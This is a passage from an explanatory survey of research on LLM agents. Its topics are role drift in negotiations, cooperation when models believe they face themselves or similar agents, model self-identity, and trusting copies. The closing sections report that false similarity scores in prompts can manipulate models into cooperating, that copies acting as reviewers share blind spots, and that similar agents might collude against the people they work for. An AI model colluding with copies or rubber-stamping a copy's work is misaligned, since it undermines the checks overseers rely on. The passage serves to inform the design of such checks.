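The most effective remedy was to make the agent state its role in every reply, in a separate field from its message. The harness passed only the message to the other agent. Role drift fell to 9% across the GPT and Claude Sonnet models tested this way. Shekkizhar and colleagues couldn't test the remedy on the Gemini 2.5 models, which included the model that drifted most, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the overall rates.

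A customer's agent that drifts into talking like a hotel's agent may be falling back on its training as a chat model, rather than mistaking itself for its partner. Chat models learn to be helpful assistants, and an assistant would ask "Is there anything else I can assist you with?" whoever it was talking to. This explanation predicts that customers' agents will drift more often than sellers' agents, because a seller that falls back on the same habit still sounds like a seller. Customers' agents did drift more often. A better test would pair a customer's agent with a partner that sounds nothing like an assistant, such as a rival bidder. If the customer's agent began to talk like a rival bidder, it would be copying its partner.

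*ATC* (2026) studied teams of agents with different jobs and found that agents that drifted further from their own role also tended to move further into another agent's role, with a correlation of 0.76. This supports the idea that agents copy one another, but some correlation is expected anyway, because a message that fits another agent's role will often fit the sender's own role less well.

*Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* (2026) uses "role drift" differently, to mean that one trained part of a system takes over the work of a neighbouring part. For example, a module that should only break a question into smaller ones may learn to include the answer in them. This raised accuracy in the paper's experiments, and it doesn't require any confusion about identity.

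Ordinary measures of success can miss role drift. In the *Echoing* study, about 93% of all conversations ended with a completed task. Drift doesn't always leave the customer worse off. In one car sale, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the buyer but talked like the dealer, offering to include a $500 camera for a total of $35,000. The seller accepted, although this was $1,000 less than it had asked.

### Playing against oneself

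An agent can keep to its own role and still believe that the other agent is itself. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested whether this belief changes how models cooperate. Their models played a public goods game, in which players decide how much to put into a shared pot. In each of 20 rounds, both players receive 10 points and contribute between 0 and 10 of them. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it equally. If a player contributes *C* and the two contribute *T* in total, that player's payoff for the round is

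(10 − C) + 1.6 × T / 2

If both players contribute everything, each gets 16 points. If neither contributes, each gets 10. If only one contributes everything and the other nothing, the contributor gets 8 and the other gets 18. Each point a player contributes returns only 0.8 points to that player, so a selfish player does best in any single round by contributing nothing.

In the first experiment, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The prompt described the opponent either as "another AI agent" or, falsely, by the model's own name, so GPT-4o was sometimes told it was playing GPT-4o. The prompt also told each model to prioritise either the common good or its own payoff, or gave only the rules. The table shows how much the average contribution changed when the prompt used the model's own name instead of "another AI agent", for games in which both players had the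 same instructions.

| Instructions to both players | GPT-4o | Sonnet 4 | Llama 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritise the common good | −2.3 | −0.4 | −1.1 | −2.8 |
| Rules only | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Prioritise your own payoff | +3.0 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +2.6 |

Believing that they were playing against themselves seemed to make cooperative players less generous and selfish players more generous. Long and Teplica suspect that models may assume their opponent is as capable as they are, and that this may make cooperative models wary of being exploited. This explanation is largely a guess, because the models rarely mentioned playing against themselves in their reasoning.

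The effect was much weaker in a second experiment, which reworded the prompts, no longer asked for reasoning and stopped repeating the rules and the opponent's name every round. For players with matching instructions, every change was smaller than 0.7 points. Selfish Llama and Qwen players even contributed slightly less when the opponent had their own name. The repeated reminders may have caused part of the original effect by making the models suspicious. In one game, Sonnet wrote that it was on the seventh reminder.

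Only the third experiment used real copies. Four instances of one model played together with the same instructions. The prompt again either gave the model's name or mentioned other AI agents.

| Instructions to all four copies | Effect of giving the model's own name |
|---|---|
| Prioritise the common good | Sonnet contributed up to 2.5 points more, Llama up to 1.5 more, and Qwen more for the first five rounds |
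| Rules only | Sonnet contributed more in the first half of the game |
| Prioritise your own payoff | Qwen contributed up to 2.5 points more, and Llama contributed less |

GPT-4o showed no statistically significant change under any instructions. For the other three models, the effect on cooperative players was the reverse of that in the first experiment. The reason for the reversal is unclear because the group size, wording and reminders had also changed. The experiments show that a name in the prompt can change how much models cooperate, but not that models generally trust or distrust themselves.

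The results may not show an effect of self-identification. A model that reads "You will play a game with GPT-4o" can tell that it faces itself only if it knows that it is GPT-4o, and models are sometimes wrong about their own names. No condition named a different model, so players may have been reacting to GPT-4o's reputation, or to having a named opponent at all. A clearer experiment would add two conditions, one naming another model and one with the prompt "The other player is a copy of you."

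### Cooperating with similar agents

An agent that cares only about its own payoff might still reasonably cooperate with a copy of itself. Suppose two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma each get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other player does, defecting earns a player one more point than cooperating. But if the other player is an exact copy in the same situation, the two will make the same choice, so the only possible results are 2 points each or 1 point each.

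Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate. Evidential decision theory treats an agent's choice as evidence of what its copy will choose, so it recommends cooperating. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice causes, and it recommends defecting because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, extended the evidential argument to players who are similar but not identical. Let *b* be the probability that the other player would change its choice in the same way if this one did. When both are cooperating, a player who switches to defecting expects

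b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b

This is less than the 2 points from cooperating whenever *b* is above one half. By the same reasoning, a player in one round of the two-player public goods game should contribute if *b* is above one quarter. The player loses 0.2 on each point it contributes, after receiving its own share of the pot, and would gain 0.8 if its partner matched that point. With four players, the threshold rises to one half.

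Kundu and colleagues told nine models how similar they were to the other player, from 0% to 100%, and had them play a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. As the stated similarity rose, six models went from always defecting to always cooperating, completing the change somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, often reasoning that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 7 of 10 trials, but never at 100%. GPT-4o chose roughly at random throughout.

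Two agents are exact copies in this sense only if they have the same prompt, tools and surrounding software as well as the same weights. An instance prompted to maximise its own payoff may choose differently from an instance of the same model prompted to pursue the common good.

In the simulations of Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, agents had to infer how similar others were from what they did. The agents, called Bayesian Reciprocators, care about other players' payoffs to the extent that they believe those players share their values:

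Uᵢ = Rᵢ + Σ Rⱼ × Bᵢⱼ

*R*ᵢ is the agent's own payoff, *R*ⱼ is another player's payoff, and *B*ᵢⱼ is the agent's belief, from 0 to 1, that player *j* values others the same way the agent does. Suppose Bob can give up 1 point to give Alice 3. He will do so if his belief that Alice is like him is above one third. The agents start with a belief of one half, so Bob gives. If Alice then gives nothing back, his belief falls below 0.05 at the simulation's usual error rate, and he stops giving. His belief would fall less if he had refused first, because Alice's refusal might then have been a response to his.

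In simulated evolution, where more successful types of player become more common, these agents usually outnumbered both selfish players and players who always helped when each pair met at least three times per generation. With nine meetings, they remained the most common type until nearly 30% of actions went wrong by accident.

Mistakes in what the agents saw did more damage. When players met only once and judged each other by watching, selfish players took over when the share of wrong observations reached about 7.5%. An agent makes this kind of mistake when it attributes one copy's action to another, so cooperation among agents that look alike may depend heavily on accurate records of who did what.

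Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' agents look for shared values in other players, regardless of whether those players run on the same software. Relying on values makes the agents harder to fool with a name, but also makes them what the paper calls parochial cooperators, who disregard the welfare of players they don't recognise as their own type.

### What a model might count as itself

Whether another instance counts as "itself" depends on what a model takes itself to be. *The Artificial Self* lists several possibilities.

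| What "I" refers to | Would a second copy be the same self? |
|---|---|
| The instance, meaning one conversation | No |
| The weights, meaning the trained parameters | Yes |
| The persona, meaning a character or pattern of behaviour | Yes, if it has the same character |
| The model with its memory, tools and prompts | Only if it shares all of these |
| The lineage, meaning successive versions of a model | Yes, and so would an older version |
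| The collective, meaning all the running instances | Both would be parts of one self |

*Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) distinguishes what kind of self a system has from how many systems have it. On this view, two instances could have functionally identical selves and still be separate.

An agent that has to act usually needs to identify itself as a particular instance. If it takes "I" to mean the weights, which its copies share, it can truthfully claim every entry in a common log as its own and still not know which task it has left to finish.

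Models don't seem to favour the instance when they have a choice. *Models differ in identity propensities* describes the experiments that accompany the essay, in which 13 models were given a description of what they were and asked to rate switching to others. When the prompt gave only a name and the words "an AI assistant", 11 of the 13 rated the persona highest. The models differed most on the collective. GPT-4o rated it 3.4 out of 5, whereas GPT-5.2 never chose to keep it, even when the prompt had assigned it.

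The descriptions strongly influenced the models. Models that started with one of the six identities in the table chose to keep it between 75% and 96% of the time. A developer can therefore probably get an agent to think of itself as one instance among many with a paragraph in the prompt.

A model's willingness to keep an identity doesn't show that the identity makes sense. In an earlier part of the experiments, 15 models gave very low ratings to switching to a self-contradictory description, with claims such as that each instance was both fully the model and a completely separate entity. But *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable*, a follow-up, found that models that start with such a description may prefer to keep it. This preference was weaker in GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

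All of these results are ratings of written descriptions, and a model could rate the persona highly and still identify its own log entries perfectly. However, *The Artificial Self* reports that telling a model to adopt a different identity can change its behaviour as much as giving it a different goal. An experiment with a shared log could test whether the assigned identity also affects self-identification. Each copy would read that it was an instance, a set of weights or a collective, do part of a job, and then mark which log entries were its own.

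### When to trust a copy

*The Artificial Self* gives several reasons why instances of one model might coordinate unusually well. They are more likely than a group of people to share goals, they could share a memory or exchange their internal states, and a strategy that works for one can spread to the others at once. The results on similarity and cooperation support part of this argument, since most of the models cooperated with players they believed were like them.

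However, that belief is easy to create without good evidence. Kundu and colleagues told models that their similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which don't predict how a player will behave. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated anyway when the score was high. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly recognised the scores as noise, but still cooperated 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Anyone who can insert a false score into the prompt could exploit this.

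Models also overestimate how similar they are to others. Kundu and colleagues had models read each other's answers and reasoning on a very difficult exam and rate how similar the other model was to themselves. The ratings were high even though the models had often given different answers. The models then played a game in which they could cooperate or defect, where everyone gets 1 point if all defect and 2 if all cooperate. They averaged 1.62 points when using their own ratings and 1.02 when using similarity scores based on how often their answers agreed. The mistaken ratings led to better results only because the other players were usually making the same mistake, and a player who defected would have taken advantage of them.

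An agent that correctly identifies another agent as its copy may still trust it too much, because copies tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that 10% of an agent's work contains an error. An independent reviewer that misses 10% of those errors would reduce the figure to 1%. A copy that misses every error it would have made itself would catch none of them, so the figure would stay at 10% and the copy's approval would provide no additional evidence that the work is correct.

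Using a different model as the reviewer should help, but perhaps less than expected. Kundu and colleagues cite research showing that models from different companies also make similar errors. They warn that widespread similarity could make many systems fail together, for example in financial markets, and that similar agents might collude against the people they work for. Cooperation between copies is desirable when they share a task, but a problem when one is supposed to check or bargain with the other.

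A developer can measure how independent a reviewer is before relying on it by having the agent and the reviewer work separately on tasks with known answers. If each is wrong on 10% of the tasks and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 1%. If both are wrong on 8%, the reviewer fails on most of the tasks the agent fails on, so its agreement adds little evidence that the agent is right.
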